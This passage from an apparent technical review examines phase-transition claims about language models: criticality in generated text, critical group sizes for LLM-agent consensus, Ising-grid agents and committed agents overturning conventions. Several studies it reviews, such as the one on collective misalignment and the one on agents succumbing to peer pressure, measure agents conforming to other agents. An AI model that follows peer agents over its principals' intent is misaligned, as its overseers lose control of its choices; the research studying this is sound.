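The correlation follows a power law in every row, but τ grows without limit in the first three and levels off in the last, with a definite threshold at 85.4%. A hierarchical language could therefore show the pattern that Nakaishi and colleagues found, with τ growing on one side of a threshold and levelling off on the other, without having an ordered phase. Kühn and Rosenow did not measure τ, but in their grammar the corresponding threshold would be where the exponent of the mutual information passes 2, since mutual information is roughly the square of the correlation.

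Two predictions distinguish this threshold from a transition to an ordered phase. In the tree model, correlations at the threshold fall as 1/r. Nakaishi and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.2 near T = 1, which is evidence against the tree model, provided that τ begins to level off at T = 1 and not somewhat higher. Below the threshold, the tree model's τ grows as a power of N that changes with temperature, whereas in an ordered phase τ grows in proportion to N at every temperature.

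It is also uncertain whether trees explain the power laws in human language. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested Lin and Tegmark's assumptions against the grammatical structure of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and other English and Japanese collections. Correlations did not decay exponentially with distance on the tree, and the trees were far from balanced. English sentences branch mostly to the right, and in a fully one-sided tree the path between two words grows in proportion to their separation, so exponential decay along the path would also be exponential in the text. Trees may still account for the power laws at the level of paragraphs and chapters, but existing collections annotated at those levels are too small to test this.

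### Repeating the measurements from text alone

The part-of-speech measurement needs only the text, so it works through any interface that accepts a temperature setting. Doubling the text length multiplies τ by 2 in an ordered phase and by 1.74 at the reported critical point, and leaves it unchanged in a disordered phase. With 1,000 texts at each length, the ratio has a standard error of about 6%, which is enough to distinguish growth from saturation. Distinguishing 1.74 from 2 takes about 4,000 texts at each length. Generating 4,000 texts of 1,024 words at each of ten temperatures produces about 41 million words. Low temperatures need more texts because loops make the share of proper nouns vary more irregularly than a bell curve.

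Plotting the correlation against separation is harder, because estimates of mutual information from n texts are too high by about (v − 1)²/(2n ln 2) bits, where v is the number of categories. With 18 parts of speech and one pair of positions per text, the error is 0.02 bits for 10,000 texts and 0.0013 bits for 160,000. Using only two categories, proper noun or not, lowers the error for 10,000 texts to 0.00007 bits.

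Chat models complicate sampling because they need a prompt and end their own responses. The analysis includes only texts of at least N words, and a text caught in a loop may never end, so loops can be overrepresented in the sample. Nakaishi and colleagues found that selecting by length made no qualitative difference for GPT-2, but this needs to be checked again for each chat model. Recording the share of texts that reach each length at every temperature shows how strong the selection is.

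The embedding measurements need less generated text, since 1,000 texts of 300 tokens total 300,000 tokens per temperature. A closed model's own embeddings are not available, but one can run its text through an open model's embedding table. This changes the measured quantity, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Ruan and colleagues, but using the same table for every model makes the results comparable across providers. Testing texts of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens would show whether the peak grows with text length.

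Freezing at low temperatures is the hardest effect to study through a commercial interface. Its natural measure is the share of pairs of texts that are identical, but rounding errors on the provider's servers make texts differ even at T = 0. Running an open model on one's own hardware, and adding numbers in a fixed order, avoids this. The control experiment with the artificial grammar needs no language model, though Kühn and Rosenow's full set of runs took about 50,000 hours of processor time.

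## The claim of a critical group size and its retest on newer models

De Marzo and colleagues looked for the largest group of agents that can agree on an arbitrary choice. All agents in a group run on the same model and start with one of two opinions, named by letters such as k and z. At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asks it to choose an opinion. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer either letter or to agree with anyone. The simulation stops when each agent has chosen about ten times.

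The models date from 2023 and 2024. In 20 simulations with 50 agents each, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo always became unanimous, and groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups running on Llama 3 70B moved towards unanimity but had not reached it when the simulations stopped.

### The majority force

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chooses the first opinion when the others' average opinion is m, which runs from −1 to +1 as in the magnet. The results for most models fit the formula

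P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

They call β the majority force. If 60% of the group supports an opinion, the average opinion m is 0.2, and an agent chooses the majority opinion with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 4. A spin in the Curie-Weiss magnet responds to the other spins in the same way, so m should settle where m = tanh(βm), and agreement should be possible only when β is above 1.

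When De Marzo and colleagues plotted P against βm for ten models in groups of 50, nine of the curves fell onto one another. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. The match reflects how single agents respond and is not evidence for a transition. The formula for P equals the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−2βm)), a standard description of choices between two options, and each model has its own fitted β.

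In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and tested nine models. The formula now needed a bias h towards one opinion:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Nearly all the curves collapsed again, with two fitted numbers for each. A more demanding test used 20 opinion pairs per model and started each group with 95% of its agents against the model's own preference. The magnet's equation predicts which groups should stay that way. At β = 2, for example, only those with |h| below 0.27 should. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed from those that returned to the preferred opinion. This is good evidence that the equation describes such groups. It also means that a group with a preference has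 a crossover instead of a critical point.

The original experiment swaps the two letters at random at every step to remove preferences for a letter. This can lower the measured β, just as averaging over the order of options flattens a curve. Suppose an agent has β = 2, but a preference for the letter k shifts its curve by 0.5 in m. Averaged over both labellings, the curve has a slope of only 0.84 at m = 0, so the group can't leave an even split, although its members follow majorities well. With "yes" and "no" as the opinions, the preference for "yes" was so strong that the averaged curve no longer fitted the formula. If models also fall back on a favourite letter when a list gets long, the measured β will decline with group size for this reason alone. Fitting the two labellings separately would show whether this happens.

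### From β to a critical size

For most models, β fell as the groups grew beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues compared it with a threshold that rises with the number of agents N:

β_t = (ln N)/2.

When β is large, each agent departs from the majority with a probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N exp(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The threshold β_t is the value of β at which this number is 1. Above β_t, the group soon becomes unanimous, in a time that grows only as the logarithm of N. Below β_t, the time grows exponentially with N, so a large group practically never becomes unanimous.

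The critical group size N_c is the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so the test gives only a lower bound on N_c.

Unanimity is a strict measure, like exact-match scoring, because one dissenter breaks it. The probability that nobody dissents at a given moment is roughly exp(−N exp(−2β)), the formula for the exact-match score with agents in place of tokens. This probability changes smoothly with both N and β. De Marzo and colleagues call β_t a crossover in one place, though elsewhere they write of a "size-induced transition". They identify the magnet's critical point, β = 1, separately.

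De Marzo and colleagues also report that the critical group size N_c grows exponentially with a model's MMLU score. The fit includes at most eight of the ten models in the study. They did not vary the group size for Claude 3 Opus because doing so was too expensive, and they left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they had only a lower bound on its N_c. Five other benchmarks gave a similar trend, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so these are not five independent confirmations.

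The exponential growth of N_c with benchmark score comes partly from the definition of N_c. If β doesn't depend on group size, the threshold gives N_c = exp(2β), so N_c rises exponentially when β rises linearly with the score. The definition also magnifies errors. Overestimating β by 0.35 doubles N_c, though the effect is smaller if β falls steeply with N. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, in versions dated one month apart, differ in N_c by a factor of 12.

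As a check, De Marzo and colleagues measured how long groups took to become unanimous. The times for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o rose steeply near the estimated critical sizes. The reported times are averages over five simulations per group size, except that GPT-4 Turbo had three simulations at 500 agents and only one at 1,000. Because the time varies between runs, a single simulation gives a poor estimate of the average.

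The values of N_c also come from one wording of the prompt. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings, two produced curves for Llama 3 70B that did not fit the formula at all, and one produced a milder misfit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 Turbo's curve was stable across the wordings. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 or 1.0 made no substantial difference to the three models tested.

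### Itkin's retest on six models

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with the original prompt. Itkin's broader aim is to replace each agent in a large simulation with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or thousand real answers. Here, Itkin estimated β from single answers to lists of different lengths, then simulated the groups with the fitted formula.

| Model | N_c from De Marzo and colleagues, where β = (ln N)/2 | β in the retest | N_c from Itkin, where β = 1 |
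|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (retest: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | falls | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | falls | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | flat at about 1.9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | stays at the top of the scale | none |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | stays at the top of the scale | none |

The three models with no critical size are all newer than the original study. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are also reasoning models, and a model that reasons before it answers can count the list, so the difference may come from counting rather than the models' age. The finding of no critical size is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that β stays flat beyond the longest list tested.

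Itkin argues that a finite critical size can't come from the magnet's equation, m = tanh(βm). For a given β above 1, the equation has a solution with agreement at every N. Agreement can disappear in larger groups only if β falls below 1, and Itkin interprets β as how well an agent can detect a weak majority in a long list. An agent that compared the two camps only by their ratio would not find a majority harder to detect in a longer list, because 60 against 40 is the same ratio as 600 against 400.

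To test this, Itkin added the tally to the prompt, so that the agent no longer had to count. GPT-4o's β then stayed high at every group size instead of falling, so the model no longer had a critical size. DeepSeek's β, which was already flat, did not change. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from turning the list into a count, and that N_c is not a thermodynamic critical point.

### Whether the limit is in reading the list

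The tally intervention shows that GPT-4o's decline is not a fixed property of groups, but it is less clear that reading is the cause. The added sentence also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the majority, and Itkin did not control for these effects separately. In another test, GPT-4o only had to name the more common opinion, without choosing one for itself, and β was flat there too. Itkin takes this as support for the reading explanation, since β flattened without a longer prompt. But if GPT-4o saw the same lists without a tally, it can find the majority in a long list when asked to. The decline would then come from the request to choose an opinion.

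De Marzo and colleagues had reached that conclusion from a similar control. They gave the models sequences of the letters k and z, with between 40% and 60% of each, and asked which was more frequent. GPT-4o was right 83% of the time for 51 letters and 76% for 501. If these answers followed the tanh formula, they would correspond to β of about 10 and 6. In the experiment with opinions, GPT-4o's β fell to about 2.2 at 80 agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo found the majority letter in 80% of the 501-letter sequences, although it could not follow the majority opinion in groups as small as 20.

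However, a string of letters is easier to read than a list of friends and their opinions. In another version of the supplement, De Marzo and colleagues kept the list of friends and asked GPT-4 Turbo for the majority opinion. β was much higher than when the model chose for itself, but here it did fall as the list grew. They concluded that counting explains only part of the effect.

Both sets of results fit a model that can count a list but often doesn't when the prompt only asks for its own opinion. A tally would then help by supplying a count that the model would not have made. Three variations could distinguish between the explanations: replacing the tally with a neutral sentence of the same length, giving a false tally that contradicts the list, and asking the model to count before choosing.

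A β that stays constant as the group grows doesn't require reading the list well either. An agent that looks at five random entries and follows their majority has a response slope of 1.875 at m = 0, whether the group has 50 members or 50,000. That is almost exactly DeepSeek's value. An agent that copies a single random entry has β = 1. DeepSeek could therefore lack a critical size even if it ignores most of the list.

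### Two thresholds for agreement

The rule β = (ln N)/2 concerns whether a group becomes unanimous, while β = 1 concerns whether a stable majority forms at all. At a constant β of 1.9, the magnet's equation gives m = 0.95, so about 97% of the agents hold the same opinion. A group of 45 then has about 1.2 dissenters on average and is unanimous roughly 30% of the time. A group of 1,000 has about 27 dissenters and is practically never unanimous.

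DeepSeek groups therefore fail near 45 agents under the original rule but never fail under Itkin's rule, because a 97% majority persists at any group size. Every model with a constant β has a critical size under the original rule, and a model could avoid one only if its β kept growing with the logarithm of N.

The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the retest, GPT-4o's β of about 7 was far above DeepSeek's, but GPT-4o has the smaller critical size by Itkin's rule because its β later falls below 1. By the original rule, GPT-4o would probably have the larger critical size, because DeepSeek's β is too low for unanimity in any group larger than about 45.

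Itkin quotes the original critical sizes as about 50 for Llama 3 70B, unreported for GPT-4o and at least 1,000 for the more capable models. The April 2025 version of the original paper gives 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and an estimate of about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, with a lower bound only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 50 may come from an earlier version, whose appendix describes the condition β(N_c) = 1 as an upper bound on the size at which a group can agree. If β falls as groups grow, this condition always gives a larger critical size than the threshold (ln N)/2 does in groups of more than seven, where (ln N)/2 exceeds 1. Itkin also quotes a correlation of about 0.75 between N_c and MMLU, whereas the April 2025 version presents an exponential fit.

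Different rules can explain why GPT-4o has a critical size of 80 in one study and 900 in the other, since β could be 2.2 at 80 agents and fall to 1 at 900. They don't explain the results for GPT-4 Turbo so easily. Its β should be about 3.5 at 1,000 agents according to De Marzo and colleagues, and 1 at about 1,600 according to Itkin. For both to be right, β would have to fall by a factor of 3.5 while the group grows by a factor of 1.6. Itkin describes a much slower decline, so the two studies must also have measured different values of β.

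*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses "critical population size" in yet another sense. Its agents meet in pairs, remember recent meetings and score points for choosing the same word. Nearly all groups reach agreement, but in small groups the choice between the two words depends on chance. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of simulations that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The critical size is the size beyond which the same word always wins. It ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

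Here larger groups are more predictable, whereas in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment they are less able to agree. The threshold also depends on the number of simulations. If the losing word's chance of winning falls exponentially with N, the group size at which no such win appears is twice as large with a million simulations as with a thousand.

### What the retest leaves open

Itkin's rule depends on the tanh formula, but another of his findings conflicts with that formula. He reports that agents followed a 75% majority every time, at every group size, and that only weaker majorities became harder to follow as groups grew. With β = 1, the formula predicts that agents follow a 75% majority only 73% of the time. If the finding holds for GPT-4o, the model's response in large groups is shallow near m = 0 and then much steeper than tanh.

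A group with such a response can agree even when the slope at m = 0 is below 1. If it starts evenly split, it tends to stay split, but once 75% of the agents share an opinion, every further choice adds to the majority. Splitting and agreement are then both stable outcomes, as at a discontinuous transition, and the critical size depends on how the group starts. Running groups from an even split and from a 75% majority would test this.

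Itkin also advises against using data collapse in N here, because no correlation length diverges. That reason is weak, since the Curie-Weiss magnet has no distances either and still has a critical point. A better reason is that β changes together with N, so neither study varies the control parameter at a fixed system size. DeepSeek's flat β makes it possible to do so. Replacing a fraction q of all choices with coin tosses changes the slope of the average response to 1.9 × (1 − q), which equals 1 at q = 0.47. One could vary q around this value in groups of several sizes and check whether the susceptibility at the critical point grows as √N, as it does in the magnet.

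Itkin notes that estimating β from answers to isolated lists, as the retest does, gives values that are too high for small groups. The critical sizes come from simulations of the fitted formula, not from groups of 900 or 1,600 real agents. The retest also used Llama 3.3 instead of Llama 3, so the critical sizes of 30 and 1,600 belong to different models. Itkin regards only the split between finite and infinite critical sizes as established, and does not claim to reproduce the original values or the exact order of the models.

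Itkin had written down numerical predictions, including one that DeepSeek would have no critical size within the tested range. But he saved each prediction to the project's repository together with its result, so readers can't tell from the record which came first. A timestamped external archive shows when the files were deposited but not when he made the predictions, as he acknowledges. Anyone can still check the measured values of β by rerunning the prompts, but the successful predictions shouldn't count as a blind test.

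## Exponents measured on lattices and networks of agents

In the experiments on critical group size, every agent sees everyone's opinion. De Nobili instead placed agents on a square grid where each one sees only its four nearest neighbours. The grid has side length L and the same connections as the two-dimensional Ising model.

### The grid experiment

Each site of the grid holds an agent whose state is "yes" (+1) or "no" (−1). The edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. At each step, a program picks an agent at random, shows it the states of its neighbours and prompts it to choose its own state. The agent has no memory. The control parameter is the sampling temperature, from 0.05 to about 3.2, and the order parameter m is the average state.

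All agents on a grid run on the same open-weight model. De Nobili ran at least six simulations for each size and temperature, half of them with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped, and discarded the first 70% of each run. The susceptibility had a peak in all three models, and its height grew with L. Fitting the height with L^(γ/ν) gave:

| Model | Grid sides | Temperature of the peak | γ/ν |
|---|---|---|---|
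| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 10, 16, 20, 24 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| Phi-4 mini (3.8 billion) | 10, 16, 20, 24 | about 0.2 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | even sides from 10 to 30 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.01 ± 0.04 |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | | | 1.75 |

On these numbers alone, Phi-4 mini would seem to belong to the Ising class.

### Separating coupling from preference

For every update, De Nobili recorded the agent's answer and the sum k of its neighbours' states, which runs from −4 to 4. A logistic regression then fitted the probability P of the answer +1:

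ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2(h + Jk).

The coupling J measures the response to neighbours, and the field h measures the preference for a word that remains when the neighbours are evenly split. The formula is exact for an Ising magnet updated one spin at a time. This magnet has its critical point at h = 0 and J = 0.4407, where a spin follows four unanimous neighbours 97% of the time and a three-to-one majority 85% of the time.

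Phi-4 mini's coupling was close to zero at every temperature, while its field fell from about 2.7 to almost nothing by T = 0.3. Agents that ignore their neighbours can't form the large regions of agreement that produce the Ising exponent, so De Nobili concludes that the match with 1.75 is a coincidence. Llama had the strongest coupling, 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its field there was 2.8. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all hold the other opinion still chooses its preferred word 94% of the time. Mistral's coupling was between 0.1 and 0.2, with large errors, and its field fell slowly. In all three models the field dominates, and an Ising magnet in a field has a gradual crossover instead of a phase transition.

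De Nobili proposes the ratio h/J as a measure of how much agreement comes from shared preference, and wants it below about 1 before treating agreement as evidence of influence. The ratio is 8 for Llama at the lowest temperature. The limit of 1 is stricter than requiring that unanimous neighbours outweigh the preference, because four of them contribute 4J and so outweigh it whenever h/J is below 4.

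### What swapping the labels does

In a swapped run, "yes" counts as −1 in both the prompt and the reply. The agents therefore read and write the same words as in an ordinary run, and only the recorded sign changes. If 90% of the agents settle on "yes", an ordinary run has m = 0.8 and a swapped run has m = −0.8. Swapping makes the average of m over all runs zero, but De Nobili acknowledges that the preference still acts within each run.

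The swap only renames the states, so the two sets of runs should mirror each other. They roughly did for Phi-4 mini (m near ±0.65) and Llama (±0.8). Mistral's ordinary runs settled near +1.0, but its swapped runs settled near −0.5. De Nobili attributes this mismatch to Mistral's strong field, but a preference for a word, however strong, acts equally in both sets. The cause could be an asymmetric starting state, a fixed default for unreadable replies, or chance differences between a few runs.

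Swapping the labels at random at every step, as De Marzo and colleagues did, removes the preference from the dynamics but also makes agents respond less to their neighbours. With Llama's coupling of 0.35 and preference of 2.8, an agent would then follow four unanimous neighbours only 53% of the time. Neither kind of swapping shows how the model would behave with the same coupling and no preference.

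### Growth without a critical point

The exponent γ/ν can be 0 or 2 without a critical point. It is 0 for independent agents, because their susceptibility is the same at every size. It is 2 if the variance of m doesn't shrink as the grid grows, because the susceptibility then grows in proportion to N = L². This happens at a discontinuous transition, but also when runs differ from one another for any other reason.

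De Nobili explains Mistral's 2.01 as ordinary small fluctuations, on the grounds that the variance of the *sum* of all states grows as N. The susceptibility is that variance divided by N, however, so ordinary fluctuations give an exponent of 0. The mismatch between Mistral's two sets of runs is a better explanation. If |m| is 1.0 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half, its variance over all runs is 0.0625 at every size. On a grid with L = 35, multiplying by 1,225 agents and dividing by T = 1.2, as De Nobili's definition requires, gives 64. The reported peak there is about 80. (This assumes that the averages pool both sets of runs and that the values of m, measured at L = 20, also hold at L = 35.)

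De Nobili suggests that Phi-4 mini's exponent resembles Ising scaling by coincidence, because the model's field falls steeply with temperature. But uncoupled agents are independent at any one temperature, so the peak should be equally high at every L, no matter how steeply the field falls. Differences between runs could again explain the exponent. Suppose that agents are independent within each run and that |m| averages 0.65 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.135. The susceptibility is then proportional to 0.58 + 0.018N, which grows 4.6-fold between L = 10 and L = 24, giving an effective exponent of 1.75. With an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the exponent is 1.03, close to Llama's. Computing the variance within each run before averaging over runs would show whether this null model applies.

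De Nobili reads Llama's exponent of 1.02 as weak cooperation, between independence and volume growth. It is also close to 1, the exponent for a Curie-Weiss magnet of N = L² spins at its critical point, where the susceptibility grows as √N, or L. *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice* (2026) uses the same √N growth as its reference for a curved grid whose inner spins also have four neighbours. Llama matches the Curie-Weiss class and Phi-4 mini matches the Ising class equally well, but in both cases the field rules out the critical point. A second exponent, for how m falls with L, would also help to separate the classes. Between L = 10 and L = 24, m at the critical point should fall by 35% in the Curie-Weiss class and by 10% in the Ising class.

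### What a 2.4-fold range of sizes can support

The exponents for Llama and Phi-4 mini each come from four grid side lengths, the largest 2.4 times the smallest. Fitting a straight line to four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so if the standard error of 0.13 comes from the scatter of the points, the 95% interval for Phi-4 mini runs from 1.19 to 2.31. That range includes the exponent for volume growth.

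The calculation of that interval also assumes a power law. The formula 0.58 + 0.018N and a power law through its end points differ by less than 4% at L = 16 and L = 20, which is too little to detect when a variance between six runs has a relative error of about 60%. At L = 100 the two formulas would differ by more than a third. But a run takes 2L⁴ calls to the model, or 200 million at that size, and De Nobili's whole study used about a billion.

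In exploratory runs, the exponents also differed between grids with odd and even sides, especially for Llama, and De Nobili reports only the even-sided results. De Nobili interprets the difference as a sign that no energy function describes the agents' behaviour. Whatever the cause, the exponents are less certain than their error bars indicate, because they depend on which grid sizes are included. The appendix lists Mistral's sides as 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, which leaves only three points for an even-sided fit up to 30.

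For comparison, *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) tests a lattice model against the Ising exponents on lattices with sides from 32 to 128. It finds γ/ν = 1.7526 ± 0.0007, which is still more than three error bars from the exact value of 1.75. It also checks the exponent of m and estimates 1/ν in two ways, getting 0.995 and 0.981 where the exact value is 1. A 2.4-fold range of sizes is enough to show that a peak grows, but not to identify a universality class.

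### Consensus times in the naming game

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured a different kind of exponent, which describes how the time a group takes to agree grows with its size and doesn't require a critical point. In the naming game, each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. A randomly chosen speaker sends one of its words to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener recognises the word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. With perfect listeners, the time until all N agents share a single word grows as N^1.5.

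In the experiment, a language model decided whether the listener recognised the word. The groups had 50, 70, 90, 110 or 150 agents, and the temperature ranged from 0.05 to 2.0, with 10 to 15 runs per setting.

| Model | Exponent, averaged over temperatures | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.61 ± 0.28 | exponent rises from about 1.3 to 2.0; agreement takes about four times as long at T = 2 |
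| Mistral (7 billion) | 1.28 ± 0.13 | almost none on the time to agreement |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | 1.59 ± 0.47 | slowest at the lowest temperature |

De Nobili and colleagues warn that these group sizes span only about half an order of magnitude, so the values are effective exponents. The rise in Llama's exponent above 1.5 could mean that it belongs to a different universality class, or that the exponent slowly approaches 1.5 in larger groups. Settling this would take groups at least ten times as large. Phi-3's exponent is a lower bound, because some runs ended before the group agreed. The paper states that all three models always reach agreement, but it also describes groups of 150 Phi-3 agents at T = 0.05 that still held more than 30 words each when the simulation stopped.

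The study's more useful result is a possible critical point. Let π be the probability that a listener accepts a word on its list, and φ the probability that it accepts a word that is not. Suppose only words A and B remain, and consider meetings between an agent that knows only A and one that knows both:

- If the A-agent speaks, the other accepts with probability π and keeps only A. The lead of A over B grows by π on average.
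- If the other agent speaks, it says A half the time, and the lead grows by π/2 on average.
- The other half of the time it says B. If the A-agent rejects the word, it adds B to its list and the lead falls by 1. If it accepts, both agents end up with only B and the lead falls by 3. The average contribution is −(½ + φ).

The lead grows if the sum, (3π − 1)/2 − φ, is positive, which requires π > (1 + 2φ)/3. Below that threshold, a large group should stay split.

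Phi-3's π fell from about 0.75 at T = 0.05 to 0.30 at T = 2, with φ near zero, so π crossed the critical value of one third. Groups of Phi-3 agents still reached agreement, which De Nobili and colleagues attribute to the groups' small size. Chance can tip 150 agents to one side when π is only slightly below one third. A simulation needs only the two probabilities π and φ, so one could run it with groups of 100,000 listeners and see whether the split becomes permanent.

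The wording of the prompt may affect both numbers. The prompt asks "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the proposed word, and the program takes "yes" to mean that the listener recognises the word. A listener that answers the question literally would say yes to words it does not know. The researchers did not test other wordings.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Another way to look for a threshold is to start with a group that already agrees and add agents that always promote the alternative. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, did this in the matching game that Flint and colleagues also used, with two letters as the options. One of the two letters usually wins when a group starts without a convention, and it is generally harder to displace:

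| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the stronger letter | Against the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on the weaker letter collapsed without any committed agents, whereas experiments with people found a threshold of about 25% committed participants. The differences between models are large, but they come partly from differences in experimental setup. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, their groups were twice as large, and each result comes from 3 runs instead of 10. For the other models, a convention counted as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, and allowing more time can lower the threshold.

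Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents with response probabilities taken from four models. They used 11 pairs of words and defined the threshold as the share of committed agents that overturns the convention in half the runs. The medians were:

| Model | Anyone can meet anyone: stronger / weaker word | Four fixed partners each: stronger / weaker word |
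|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% / 0.2% | 31% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% / 10% | 12% / 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% / 23% | 42% / 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% / 26% | 13% / 10% |

Fixed partners make most models easier to tip, but Llama's stronger words become harder to displace. The position of the committed agents matters even more. On a network where some agents have far more links than others, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were in the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were in the least-connected positions.

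These three numbers are closer than they seem. An agent takes part in interactions in proportion to its number of links, so one can use the network's degree distribution to convert each threshold into a share of interactions:

| Network | Position of the committed agents | Share of agents | Approximate share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal links | best connected | 2.6% | 16% |
| | random | 16.0% | 16% |
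| | least connected | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly equal links | best connected | 6.4% | 13% |
| | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| | least connected | 15.4% | 13% |

The median threshold therefore barely depends on position when it is measured as a share of interactions, which makes that share a better control parameter than the number of agents.

### Whether tipping is a phase transition

In theory, it can be. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to the Curie-Weiss equation and calculated when the existing majority stops being a stable solution. With β = 2 and no bias, this happens when stubborn agents make up 16% of the whole group, and with β = 4, at 29%. The majority then disappears in a jump, as at a discontinuous transition. (De Marzo and colleagues count stubborn agents per ordinary agent, so their value for 16% of the group is 0.19.)

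Across nine models, the predicted and observed tipping points agreed well on average. In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and later left, and the group kept its new opinion, which is good evidence for two stable states. The paper's hysteresis loops, in which the tipping point depends on whether the number of stubborn agents is rising or falling, are weaker evidence. The program made only 50 updates after each change, about one per agent, so part of the difference between the two tipping points may be because the group was still responding to the last change.

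None of these studies measures how the tipping point changes with the number of agents, N. In theory, a group just below the tipping point switches only through a chance fluctuation, and the logarithm of the waiting time grows as N times the 3/2 power of the distance from the tipping point. For a fixed waiting time, the observed tipping point should therefore be lower than its infinite-size value by an amount that shrinks as N^(−2/3). Unlike measuring the critical group size, testing this prediction would vary the committed share and the number of agents independently.

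Passaro and colleagues varied group size in their study of how conventions form. Groups based on Llama 3.1 never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, at any size from 1,000 to 100,000. When each agent had four fixed partners, the groups agreed in every run at every size. Reshuffling the partners before every meeting prevented agreement. The contrast between fixed and unrestricted partners holds over a hundredfold range of sizes, which makes it much better evidence for two distinct phases than any of the fitted exponents, although it concerns only one pair of words and one model.

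*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports that committed agents fragment a group instead of persuading it. The study fitted a rule for how eight small open models revise their confidence in a claim, then simulated 10,000 agents. Raising the committed share from 0 to 10% moved the average confidence by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 10% for Mistral 7B.

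This doesn't contradict the tipping results, because most of the thresholds above exceed 10%. The fragmentation may also come from how consensus is defined, as a standard deviation below 0.12. Committed agents always have a confidence of 0.95. If they make up 10% of the group and the other 90% agree perfectly on 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.135, which is above the cutoff. Leaving the committed agents out of the calculation would show whether the others disagree.

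*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) finds that an agent's probability of changing its opinion follows an S-curve as pressure increases, and describes the steep part of the curve as a critical region. The curve describes a single agent's response rather than a group's phase transition, though it can help predict such a transition.

### Running these experiments on commercial models

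De Nobili's regression uses only prompts and replies, so it can be run through any interface. The main obstacles are that it takes a billion calls and requires setting the temperature, which many leading models no longer allow.

Most of the calls in the original study were unnecessary. An agent on the grid has no memory and sees only its four neighbours' words, so 16 probabilities, one for each arrangement of those words, describe its behaviour at a given setting. Measuring each probability with 1,000 calls at 20 temperatures takes 320,000 calls, compared with about 140 million for Llama in the original study. An ordinary computer can then use these probabilities to simulate grids of any size. If a model has no temperature setting, the experimenter can replace a varying fraction of its replies with coin tosses.

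Agents with memory need a larger table, with response probabilities for every possible memory. Flint and colleagues extracted these from token probabilities, including for GPT-4o, and checked their simulations against groups of real agents. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories, so sampling each one 100 times would take 136,500 calls. Some memories need more calls than others. In a group that already agrees, almost every agent remembers five successes, and the convention's stability depends on how often such an agent deviates. A hundred calls can't distinguish a deviation rate of 0.1% from 1%.

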